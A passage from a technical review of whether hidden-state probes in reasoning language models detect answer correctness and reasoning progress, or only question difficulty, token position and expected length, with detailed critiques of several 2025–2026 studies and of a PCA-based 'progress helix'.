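The pooled score at four tokens matches David's, but the score within problems is at chance. The pooled score then falls quickly as the response goes on, which would be odd if the probe were tracking how the attempt was going. Bulut attributes the fall to information about the question that is still present in the first few hidden states and fades as the model writes.

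A probe trained across problems might miss a weak signal about individual attempts, so Bulut also subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training. The within-problem AUROC was still at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32, and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. Separate probes for each of the 22 problems found most of the signal in three of them. In two of those three, the wrong attempts were a sixth to a quarter as long as the right ones, because the model answered with hardly any reasoning.

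These results cover the first 512 tokens, when a reasoning model often hasn't stated an answer yet. They don't show what a probe reads at an intermediate answer hundreds or thousands of tokens later.

A second test, with the analysis fixed in advance, measured whether early signals improve on a question-only baseline, which has no information about the attempt. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text and which model was used. On 33 held-out runs of two small models, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty and how fast its hidden states changed, gave 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test did not establish a gain but was too small to rule out a useful one.

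Bulut names four earlier papers that report AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95 without a question-only baseline, including David's, Zhang and colleagues' work on intermediate answers, and Yuan and colleagues' work on errors. Predictors that never see the trace reach similar AUROCs. The one that scored 0.873 on DeepSeek-R1's attempts usually had only one other attempt to use, and the same method scored 0.917 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Question difficulty could therefore account for scores in the published range, depending on how much it varies within a given study.

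Afzal and colleagues, whom Bulut does not discuss, included something close to the missing baseline when they compared their probe with BERT. But the probe already outperformed BERT before the model had written anything, so its lead probably reflects a better estimate of how hard that model would find the question.

### Breakthroughs and token budgets

Bulut applies a similar control to claims about breakthroughs, the points in a trace where the model suddenly becomes able to solve the problem. Researchers usually look for these points by cutting the trace at successive places and having the model continue several times from each cut. If most continuations succeed from some point on, that point looks like a breakthrough. But each continuation has a limited number of tokens, and a later cut leaves less work. The success rate may jump only because the remaining work now fits within the limit.

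To separate the two explanations, Bulut compared continuing with starting over. Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B each worked on 89 MATH problems, which gives 178 combinations of model and problem. The traces were cut at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens, and the model continued four times from each cut with 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. Fresh attempts at the same problem had total budgets of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The advantage of a partial trace of length $t$ is

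$$\mathrm{adv}(t) = \hat p(t; B) - \hat R(t + B),$$

the success rate when continuing with $B$ more tokens, minus the success rate of fresh attempts that may spend the same total.

Only one of the 178 combinations had a partial trace that beat starting over by at least 50 percentage points on a problem that fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens didn't solve. Breakthroughs may be more common than one in 178, because a later breakthrough could have appeared in only 51 of the combinations. In the other 127, the model either never reached the required success rate (84) or reached it within the first 16 tokens (43).

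The partial traces were still useful. In all nine cases where the token totals matched exactly, continuing from the partial trace beat starting over, by a median of 31 percentage points. Starting over with a larger token budget usually did as well, so most of the benefit of continuing was that it used fewer tokens.

Token limits can also corrupt a probe's training labels. When Kirin let a model write at most 224 tokens on grade-school problems, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could extract were correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would have learned, in large part, to predict which solutions would hit the token limit.

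### Comparing attempts at the same question

Yuan and colleagues ran a within-question test only on complete responses, so it doesn't support their finding that the first step already predicts the outcome. Four ordinary models attempted 50 problems five times each. For problems with both right and wrong responses, the researchers measured the gap between the two groups' probe error scores using Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap by the spread of the scores.

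| Model | Gap in mean error score (wrong minus right) | $d$ | Approximate within-question AUROC | Problems with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.198 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.237 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.203 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.048 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 18 |

Yuan and colleagues give the range of $d$ in their text as 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match these values. The AUROCs in the table were converted from $d$, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores with equal spread. For Qwen2.5-3B, the within-question AUROC is about 0.65, compared with 0.956 across problems. The within-question signal seems real for three of the four models, but it is much weaker than the pooled scores suggest.

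The one reasoning model in the study, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, showed no such signal. Its $d$ was −0.30, so wrong responses got slightly lower error scores than right ones, though the difference was well within chance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model had too few problems with both right and wrong responses. It had 14, but Qwen2.5-7B had a $d$ of 0.63 with only 13. Both samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

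Choosing among several responses to one question is also a within-question test, because a score that depends only on the question would be the same for all of them. With 12 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, the probe chose a correct response 62% of the time. Choosing at random scored 56%, choosing the most common answer scored 75%, and a perfect selector would have scored 88%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than random choice, at 70% compared with 72%.

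Kirin's study of looped models is the most careful attempt to separate the two kinds of information. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. The main model in the study, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. The task was to decide whether a statement followed from a few facts and rules. The probe read the first 48 tokens of each response and skipped responses that had already stated an answer by that point.

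On 599 questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had chosen and 0.686 for the number of reasoning steps a question needed combined with the length of its prompt. Kirin then wrote 1,164 new questions that all needed three or four steps, and fixed the analysis before generating any responses. The new baseline, which combined token probabilities with six facts about the question, scored 0.681. The hidden states alone scored 0.683. Adding them to the baseline raised its score by 0.053 to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain, −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero. This baseline is stricter than any practical one because one of the six facts was which option was correct, which would not be available for a new question.

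When a correct and a wrong response answered the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, which is above chance (interval 64% to 83%). Kirin then looked at how the paired responses differed. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong response stated its answer first in 78%. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the pairs where the wrong response did not answer first. It seems to have detected responses that were moving quickly toward an answer. This resembles Bulut's finding that some wrong attempts skip the reasoning and are recognizable from the start.

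Much of this information is also in the text. DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification, scored 0.719 on the same 73 pairs after fine-tuning on the same 48 tokens, compared with 0.740 for the probe. The effect did not clearly appear elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school problems and 57% on a related model, and both uncertainty intervals include chance.

### When a wrong step fits the text before it

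Even with the question held fixed, a probe could learn to detect whether a step agrees with the steps before it instead of whether it is correct, because in most training data correct steps do both. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by tampering with the prefix, the text before the step being scored. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved tasks by calling software tools over several turns. GPT-4o-mini rewrote one earlier turn to contain a plausible error, and everything else stayed the same.

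Probes trained on the original traces became much less accurate on the tampered ones, even though the turn they scored had not changed. On one of the two benchmarks, their accuracy was about 85 to 90% when the error was in the previous turn, and 60 to 68% when it was at least seven turns back. Simple statistics about where the model directed its attention lost less accuracy.

Kim and colleagues then built cases where agreement and correctness conflict. Some turns continued smoothly but were wrong, while others were correct and contradicted the earlier error. All three hidden-state probes scored at or below chance, so they tended to rate the smooth but wrong turns higher. A probe on attention statistics scored well above chance.

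The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of how that test was built. In the main text, right and wrong turns both follow a tampered prefix, but in the appendix only the right turns do, and the wrong turns follow an intact one. If the appendix is correct, a probe that gave lower scores after any tampering would also fall below chance, even if it didn't detect agreement. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, and it shows that the probe's score depends on more than the turn itself.

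A probe that favors agreement with earlier text would give too low a score to a step where the model corrects itself. In the invented trace about numbers divisible by 2 or 5, for example, step 3 correctly replaces 70 with 60 but contradicts the text before it. Kim and colleagues did not test a model that writes long reasoning traces, where contradicting an earlier step is common and the hidden states may represent it differently.

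### Failures that difficulty does not explain

Subhnil and colleagues found that, on the 8B model, their main correctness probe missed wrong traces about equally often whether they were unrecoverable from the start or ruined by a single step. It missed 80% of the first group and 81% of the second, meaning that it scored them at 0.5 or higher. They treated a point in a trace as recoverable if continuations from it, or from any later point, succeeded more than 10% of the time. A probe that measured only difficulty would have given its lowest scores to the first group, because the model can hardly ever solve those problems.

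Difficulty also doesn't explain why the probe missed only 47% of the traces that stayed recoverable. Among traces whose best success rate was above 75%, the probe missed 82% of those ruined by one step and 48% of those that stayed recoverable. After adjusting for best success rate, trace length, answer position and rated problem difficulty, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss ruined traces. On the 4B model, the adjusted gap was only 3.7 points.

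Subhnil and colleagues removed the part of the probe's overall score that could be predicted from length, rated difficulty, the source of the problem and two features of the answer. The AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 on the 4B model and 0.72 on the 8B model, so the score depended partly on these variables. What remained of the score may still reflect difficulty, because a dataset's rating is a poor measure of how hard a problem is for a particular model. A within-question AUROC would be a better test, and the same data would allow it because each problem had at least four attempts.

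A probe that tracked the reasoning should also help to find the step that made a trace go wrong. That step usually comes about 70 to 75% of the way through, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always picks the same relative position. On the 4B model, a probe trained specifically to find the step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and the probe scored lower than the rule in all ten training runs. On the 8B model, they tried only one kind of probe, which scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

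The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in these negative results. An alignment error made the probes read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. The location of each ruinous step is also uncertain because it is estimated from a small number of continuations. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the step, but too little for a single probe to be useful.

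### How much the replies establish

The best reply to the difficulty objection is that probes have some ability to distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same question. Kirin's 74% and three of Yuan and colleagues' four comparisons are above chance, and difficulty can't explain this because the question is fixed. ReProbe's success at choosing among ten responses is further evidence, although token probabilities did equally well. But these signals are modest and partly visible in the text, and at least in Kirin's data they largely reflect how soon the model answers.

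Transfer between datasets is limited evidence that a probe detects correctness. A probe trained on grade-school problems that still works on competition problems has not just memorized its training questions, but it may have learned to detect difficulty instead. Difficulty should transfer between sets of mathematics problems at least as well as correctness does.

A better argument would be that probes work equally well whether a task is easy or hard for the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides some evidence of this for probes that predict whether a hidden state taken from a chain of thought will lead to the right answer when inserted into a prompt without one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks and had no significant correlation with the model's accuracy on the task. The probe scored 0.88 even on multistep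 arithmetic, where the model was right only 0.4% of the time without a chain of thought. The probes therefore don't work only on tasks the model finds easy, but they could still be detecting which questions within a task are harder. They also weren't trained to predict whether a reasoning trace is correct.

Sometimes users need to know how difficult a question is. For example, a system that sends hard questions to a larger model has to choose the model before there is an answer to judge. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found that a difficulty probe was the best predictor of how robust a reasoning model's answer to a problem would be, ahead of the problem's length and how familiar its text was to the model. The comparison used only 34 cases for the smaller models.

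A model can also decline to answer when a probe's score is low. In Kirin's logic task, accepting the 70% of answers with the highest probe scores gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% when answers were ranked by simple features such as length and token probabilities. That probe used nearly the whole response. The probe that used only the first 48 tokens added no measurable benefit once several finished answers to the same question could be compared.

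Bulut says difficulty can be used to choose the best of several attempts, but this contradicts the formula above, because a score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt at it. Deciding when to stop a trace similarly requires a score that changes at the right moment within one attempt.

### Controls for a convincing correctness probe

A good test of a correctness probe samples several attempts at each question and reports the within-question AUROC next to the pooled one. It needs many questions, because only those with both right and wrong attempts contribute to the within-question AUROC. Bulut had 22 such questions out of 128, and Kirin's 73 held-out pairs came from 43 questions. The margin of error should be calculated by resampling questions, since answers to the same question are not independent.

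With only one attempt per question, researchers can compare the probe with a question-only baseline, which should be as strong as possible. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt makes a better baseline than a human difficulty rating, because it can measure how hard the question is for that particular model. When Kirin added this state, the baseline's AUROC rose from 0.681 to 0.709. The first 48 tokens of the response still added 0.049, and this time the interval, 0.008 to 0.089, excluded zero.

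Comparing two intermediate answers from the same trace controls for difficulty, because both answer the same question. But the wrong answer usually comes first, so a probe could rank the pair correctly from position alone. Comparing answers at similar positions in different attempts at the same question controls for both difficulty and position.

Where the probe reads a trace must not depend on the label. In an early version of one experiment, Kirin cut each response where the correct number first appeared, so that the probe wouldn't see it. This made the cutoff depend on whether the model had found the answer. The token limit also has to be high enough that responses aren't labeled wrong just because the model ran out of tokens.

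A probe shows that hidden states contain more than the text only if it outperforms a fine-tuned language model that reads the same tokens, since simple word counts are too weak a baseline. Testing whether the probe detects correctness rather than confidence or agreement requires cases where these differ, such as a correction that contradicts earlier steps or a wrong answer that has stopped changing.

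None of the studies above applied all of these controls to intermediate answers in long traces. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-question test would substantially shrink the results that Zhang and colleagues report. Testing the baseline would require only their existing questions and labels, not new traces.

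## Do hidden states show how much reasoning is left?

A progress probe is trained to predict position in the trace or the number of tokens left, whereas researchers have to control for position when they test a correctness probe. Progress probes clearly beat chance, but it is less clear that they detect how close the model is to a solution. A probe can do well just by combining the number of tokens written so far with an estimate of how long such traces usually run.

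### What counts as progress

The usual definition comes from research on search algorithms, where progress is the number of options explored so far divided by the number explored by the end. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard apply it to a trace in which the model has written $k$ tokens and has $r$ still to write:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{k}{k + r}.$$

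For a finished trace, $r$ is easy to compute. For an unfinished one, it has no single value, because reasoning models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same beginning can lead to continuations of very different lengths. After 2,000 tokens, progress is 0.67 if 1,000 more tokens follow and 0.25 if 6,000 more follow. If the two are equally likely, the average progress is 0.46. A probe that output 0.46 would be off by 0.21 in either case, and no other prediction would have a lower average error. Dividing 2,000 by the expected total length of 5,500 tokens gives a different estimate, 0.36.

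Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this ambiguity in three small reasoning models. They cut 500 traces on MATH problems at six points each and had the model write eight continuations from each cut. On average, the progress implied by one continuation differed from the mean of the eight by 0.065 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.059 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 0.027 for Qwen3-4B. Real traces are therefore much less ambiguous than the example. For Qwen3-4B, the beginning of a trace largely determines its length.

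The definition has a more basic limitation, which is that every token counts as progress, whatever it contributes. In the invented trace about numbers divisible by 2 or 5, progress is only 0.25 when the text first states 60, and two re-checks of that answer supply the other 0.75. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) uses a definition closer to the everyday meaning. If $P_t$ is the chance of a correct final answer after step $t$, the step's progress in accuracy is $P_t - P_{t-1}$. Its progress in length is

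$$L_{t-1} - L_t - \mathrm{Len}(c_t),$$

where $L_t$ is the expected number of tokens left after step $t$ and $\mathrm{Len}(c_t)$ is the length of the step itself. A step that takes 100 tokens and leaves 100 fewer to write scores zero, because it brought the end no closer than expected. If the model was already certain to answer 60, the re-checks make no progress in accuracy.

Estimating these quantities requires many continuations from every step, whereas relative position can be computed from the finished trace alone. Probe studies therefore use relative position or the number of remaining tokens. Even a perfect probe of this kind would predict where the text ends rather than where the model solves the problem. These points are close together when the model stops soon after solving the problem, but a model that overthinks keeps writing long after that.

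### What token position and expected length can explain

A probe can estimate progress as $k/\hat T$, the number of tokens written so far divided by the expected total, without using any information about how the solution is going. Hidden states contain information about both numbers.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) introduced *LARFT*, a method for training models to write to a requested length. They fitted regressions to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the length of a response. At the last token, the regressions could predict the length from layer 2 onward. At the first token, they could predict it only from about layer 10. The first layers seem to encode the number of tokens written so far, while estimating the total seems to take more computation.

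In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the length of a reasoning model's trace before it began. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the marker that opens the trace, using problems from MATH. The correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 across models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For one distilled Qwen model it was 0.84, so the probe accounted for about 70% of the variance in length.

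Much of this signal probably reflects problem difficulty. MATH sorts its problems into five difficulty levels, and Sheng and colleagues compared the average hidden state at the easiest level with the average at each harder one. The four difference vectors pointed in almost the same direction, and their size grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model went on to write. Information about difficulty, which makes correctness probes hard to interpret, therefore also helps to predict length.

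A probe could place token 1,500 near the middle of a trace from the token's position and a predicted length of 3,000 tokens, without any information about the reasoning itself. To establish that a probe uses more than this, researchers would have to show that it is more accurate than a predictor given only position and predicted length, or that its estimate changes when the reasoning takes an unexpected turn.

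### The thinking progress vector

The first probe built specifically to track progress through a reasoning trace came from Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*. They sampled 30 problems from MATH-500 and 30 from GSM8K, and had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B write five responses to each. They kept the traces that ended and labeled token $j$ of a trace of $N$ tokens with its relative position, $j/N$. Then they fitted a linear regression to the last layer's hidden states, choosing the weights $\theta$ that minimize

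$$\sum_j \left(\theta \cdot h_j - \frac{j}{N}\right)^2$$

over all the training traces. They call $\theta$ the thinking progress vector. A two-layer neural network did no better.

The researchers held out about a fifth of the problems for testing and kept all responses to a problem on the same side of the split. That left around six test problems per dataset. There are many tokens, but tokens from the same trace are far from independent. In later experiments, the researchers used 80 MATH-500 problems for training and the other 420 for testing.

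Predictions at single tokens were noisy, so Eisenstadt and colleagues smoothed them with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. They also trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one token to the next. Its error was lower than that of the linear probe, which reads one token at a time, and its predictions rose smoothly over the trace. But the network could be using its memory to count tokens, so its lower error doesn't show that it extracts more information about the reasoning.

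Transfer to new data is better evidence. The recurrent network trained on MATH-500 also worked on GSM8K with only slightly higher error, although GSM8K problems usually need shorter traces. A counter that assumed the typical MATH-500 length would underestimate progress on those problems. The linear probe's error also stayed low across traces of different lengths, and on one example problem its predictions still tracked progress under four different instructions, two of which asked for brevity. These results rule out a counter with one fixed expected length, but not one that adjusts the expected length to the question and the instructions. The researchers did not test such a baseline.

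Predicted progress sometimes falls, which an estimate based only on counting tokens couldn't do unless the expected length changed. Eisenstadt and colleagues found that noticeable drops often coincide with self-checking. In one trace, the model solves a combinatorics problem by the counting principle, then starts again with the permutation formula at token 665, where predicted progress drops. On average across the dataset, the words "again", "hmm", "wait" and "problem" lowered the prediction most, while "right", "so" and "okay" raised it.

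The drops show that the probe responds to the text, but they don't fit the idea that it measures how close the model is to a solution. At token 665, the model already had a solution. The second method was meant to confirm it, so more text was likely to follow, but the model was no further from a solution. The word averages may also have a simpler explanation, because a linear probe can learn which words tend to appear early or late in a trace. Eisenstadt and colleagues found in steering experiments that adding the vector shortened traces, which they take as evidence that the model uses this information.

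### Probes and progress reports compared with position

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues used far more data and included position baselines. Their three models each wrote one trace for the same 25,175 mathematics questions. The probes predicted which tenth of the trace a token came from, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers used traces longer than 16,000 tokens only for testing. The results below are for a linear probe in the middle of each model, which was the most accurate on the shorter traces.

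| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Mean error in bins | Accuracy, longer traces | Mean error in bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 1.57 | 13.1% | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 1.43 | 25.2% | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 1.09 | 21.2% | 2.02 |

The 35.9% accuracy understates how close the predictions are, because they miss by only about one bin on average. Always choosing the fifth bin would give a mean error of 2.5 bins. On the longer traces, the DeepScaleR probe does worse than that baseline.

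A probe that had learned to convert token counts into bins would fail in this way, because its conversion would be wrong for traces much longer than any it was trained on. But hidden states 20,000 tokens into a trace may also be unlike anything in the training data, which would make any kind of probe less accurate. The drop in accuracy is therefore consistent with the probe counting tokens but doesn't prove that it does.

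It is more informative to compare the probes directly with a baseline based on position. The simplest useful one divides the number of tokens so far by the average trace length for that dataset. On traces from three mathematics benchmarks, this baseline was off by 18.5 percentage points for DeepScaleR and 23.7 for Qwen3-0.6B, while the best probes were off by 15.7 and 19.2. On traces above 16,000 tokens, the best probe for Qwen3-4B was off by 13.7 points, compared with 36.7 for the baseline, but the best probe for DeepScaleR was no better than the baseline. These long-trace results come from only 30 to 40 traces per model, and they look better than they should because the best of six probes was picked afterward.

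Probes can therefore extract more than position and a dataset's average length. The extra information could still be the expected trace length for each question, which Sheng and colleagues' probes could extract before the trace began. Adding the hidden states from the end of the question to the probe's input didn't help, but the current hidden state may already contain the relevant information from them.

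Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained the models to report their own progress. They inserted the true progress percentage after each segment of text in traces from DeepSeek-R1, then fine-tuned the three models on the result. Because the percentages appear at fairly regular intervals, a model could learn to extrapolate from earlier ones. A second version of the training discouraged this by hiding earlier percentages at random.

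The best of these models, Qwen3-4B with hidden markers, had a mean absolute error of 0.161 on a progress scale from 0 to 1 in mathematics. Always reporting 0.5 would give an error of about 0.25, and the dataset-average baseline gave 0.238. The smallest model had an error of at least 0.280, which is worse than always reporting 0.5. For DeepScaleR with hidden markers, one table lists an error of 0.295 and another lists 0.218, so it is unclear whether that model beat its baseline of 0.238.

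The good result for Qwen3-4B looks a lot like counting tokens toward an expected total. Another baseline takes the model's previous report, works out the total length it implies, and calculates progress at the next marker from the new token count. For example, a report of 20% after 1,000 tokens implies a total of 5,000, so the prediction after 1,200 tokens is 24%. This baseline had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.162 for the model's actual reports, so each new report added almost no information beyond the previous report and the number of tokens written since. Deleting the earlier reports from the text did not increase the model's error, so it wasn't simply copying them. It seems to form an estimate of the total length that changes little from one marker to the next.

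There is room for a better predictor. Qwen3-4B's reports had an error of 0.161, and the randomness of its continuations accounts for an error of only about 0.027. The gap is large, though the two figures come from somewhat different problems, since those behind the 0.161 figure include olympiad questions.

The same models also produced progress reports on five kinds of logic puzzle that were not in their training data. Qwen3-4B's error of 0.157 there isn't good evidence of transfer, because dividing the token count by the median length for each kind of puzzle gave an error of 0.061. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same baseline gave an error of 0.008, which is possible only if nearly all the traces have the same length. The models solved almost none of these puzzles, so many of the traces probably ran to the token limit. The test can't show whether the reports follow the reasoning.

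### Predicting the number of tokens left

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, July 2026) tested a baseline that the earlier studies lacked, an expected length for each prompt. The main probe uses the hidden states of all layers at one token to predict how many tokens remain. The paper compared this probe with two simpler predictors. One always predicts the dataset's median number of remaining tokens. The other, a countdown, uses a linear probe to estimate the total length from the last token of the prompt, then subtracts one for each token written.

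The countdown has exact knowledge of position and a length estimate tailored to the prompt, but no information about what the model has written. Wherever the main probe beats it, the hidden states must contain information that arrived during the response. The errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens, were:

| Dataset | Constant | Countdown | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
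| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts (reasoning problems) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |

The probe beat the constant in all 20 cases, which covered three models and seven datasets with one combination missing. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 cases and lost by more than one token in five. This suggests that the estimate made before the first token accounts for most of the probe's accuracy on some datasets, while on others the response adds useful information. The probe may lose to the countdown even when the response adds information, because it has to infer the current position, which the countdown is given exactly.

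The updates may come from the text of the response rather than from insight into the problem. As a response goes on, its text shows whether the model has chosen a brief or a thorough approach, and phrases that introduce a final answer show that the end is near. Merzouk and colleagues compared their prompt-based estimate with a predictor that used only the prompt's length and words. On GSM8K, this predictor achieved half of the estimate's improvement over the constant. They ran no such comparison for the text of the response.

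As a control, they trained the same probe after shuffling the labels within each response, so it could learn how long a response was but not where each token was in it. On GSM8K, its error was 67.6 tokens, close to the 70.2 from predicting a constant, while the probe trained on unshuffled labels had an error of 34.5. Nearly all of that probe's advantage over the constant came from tracking position within the response.

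These results also concern much shorter texts than reasoning traces. The three main models are ordinary instruction-tuned ones, and each response was limited to 1,024 tokens. Merzouk and colleagues discarded responses that reached the limit, because their true length is unknown. For Llama-3.1-8B, this removed under 1% of responses on GSM8K but 31 to 37.5% on OpenThoughts, the dataset most like the problems that reasoning models work on. The countdown also beat the probe on OpenThoughts for two of the three models, so the evidence for updating during the response is weakest on the dataset most relevant to long reasoning.

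Probes transferred between datasets better when they were trained on ordinary questions than when they were trained on counting. Two of the seven datasets ask the model to count up or down to a given number, and the other five consist of ordinary questions. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the constant baseline of the dataset they were tested on in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on counting did so in two of 28, both when tested on the other counting task. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a number in the prompt fixes the length of a counting response, so a probe can use any direction that encodes this number, even if that direction is unrelated to length in other tasks. With ordinary questions, the probe has to find a more general signal.

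Beating a constant prediction is a weak test, though. On MMLU-Pro, a Llama probe trained on GSM8K passed it with an error of 164 tokens, compared with 172 for the constant and 122 for a probe trained on MMLU-Pro.

### What happens at "Wait"

Merzouk and colleagues also measured how the estimate changes when a model retracts something. They used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K because Llama never generated "Wait" on that dataset. Qwen3-4B generated it 55 times, in 45 of 1,287 responses. On average, the estimated number of remaining tokens rose by 72.8 at "Wait" tokens and fell by 0.7 at comparison tokens, which were taken from similar positions in responses where the probe's errors were of similar size. The estimate rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the comparison tokens.

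The jump at "Wait" matches the falls in predicted progress that Eisenstadt and colleagues saw at the same word, in different models and with a different prediction target. The amount of reasoning actually left never rises as the model writes, so the jump does not reflect position in the text. It is also a reasonable update, because the model picks its words partly at random and more text is likely to follow once it has written "Wait".

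The jump doesn't show that the model has estimated how much extra reasoning the retraction will cause. The comparison tokens were different words, so the probe may have learned only that many tokens usually follow "Wait". In that case, it would add about 70 tokens wherever the word appeared. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this. Of the 55 cases, 53 came from the quarter of responses on which the probe was least accurate. In their illustration, the estimate jumps from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remain, so it improves but is still far too low.

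Comparing how much the estimate rises at different occurrences of "Wait" would distinguish the explanations. If it rises more before a long re-check than before a short one, the hidden state contains information about the reasoning to come, but if it rises by the same amount each time, the probe is responding only to the word.

### A helix with one turn

Some researchers have looked for the shape that hidden states trace as reasoning progresses, instead of training a probe. Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe a helix that makes exactly one turn between the start and the end of a chain of thought in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* (ICML 2026). They studied Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models on GSM8K and on an artificial arithmetic task.

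They found the path with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the direction in which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They then used Fourier analysis to break the trace into waves that each complete a whole number of cycles over its length. The one-cycle wave dominated and grew stronger from layer to layer, which gives the path the shape of an elliptical cone. If this were a gauge built into the model, the angle around the helix would indicate relative position.

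The difficulty is that PCA produces waves from data that contain no gauge at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what it does to a random walk, a path whose every step is random and independent of the others. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the position along component $j$ after $t$ of $n$ steps is proportional to

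$$\frac{1}{j}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi j t}{n}\right).$$

The first two components account for more than three quarters of the variance. A GSM8K solution often has a few hundred tokens, and each hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a chain of thought can meet the condition on dimensions.

At first sight, this doesn't produce a helix. The first component makes half a cycle and the second makes a whole one, and plotting one against the other gives an open parabola rather than a loop. Fourier analysis changes the picture because it allows only whole cycles. It represents most of the first component's half cycle, 72% of its variance, as a sine wave with one full cycle. The second component is already a cosine wave with one full cycle. Together, the one-cycle parts are

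$$\big(0.85\,\sin(2\pi t/n),\; 0.5\,\cos(2\pi t/n)\big),$$

which is an ellipse that the path goes around exactly once. A random walk therefore yields one turn and a dominant one-cycle wave. Movement in a straight line at constant speed also has 61% of its variance in the one-cycle wave.

Hidden states don't follow a pure random walk, since each one depends heavily on the current word. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also found the waves in walks with momentum and in walks that a force pulls back toward the center. The growth from layer to layer also has an ordinary explanation, since each layer adds to the hidden state and usually makes the vector longer.

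Other researchers have treated such shapes with caution. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports turning points in a PCA plot of a model's training but accepts them as meaningful only because an independent measurement shows the same trend. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a different helix, which represents numbers with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They are "cautious of low frequency Fourier components", and a wave with one cycle per trace has the lowest possible frequency. In neuroscience, Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that patterns that look simple and intuitive after PCA can mislead.

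The shape of the progress helix is not evidence that it tracks progress, though the helix may not be an artifact. Repeating the analysis on only the first half of each trace would be a simple test. A helix that tracks progress should make half a turn there, while an artifact would again make a full turn, because PCA and Fourier analysis fit their waves to the length of whatever data they receive. As independent evidence, Rufail and colleagues report that intervening on the helix changed the length of the output.

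Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found that longer generations also mechanically change statistics such as how direct or curved the path of the hidden states is. After they corrected for length, harder problems still had differently shaped paths in programming, mathematics and logic. The path's shape therefore reflects more than length, but this result links it to problem difficulty rather than to progress through the reasoning.

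### Traces that never finish

An estimate of remaining length would be most useful for a trace that never ends, but such a trace has no endpoint from which to compute a progress label. Eisenstadt et al. and Merzouk et al. both excluded unfinished responses from their data, so their probes were trained only on finished ones.

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection…*, tried to predict these cases directly. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 problems from past AIME exams, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished reasoning on 113 problems and got 96.5% of those right. It was still reasoning at the limit on the other 87 and got 11.5% of those right.

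In a second run, where 62% of the traces finished, Oladri and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state at token 150 to predict whether a trace would finish. The best of the model's 28 layers gave an AUROC of 0.608, which is weak and slightly inflated. Choosing the best of 28 layers favors layers that scored well by chance, and the researchers replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so even noise would score above 0.5 on average.

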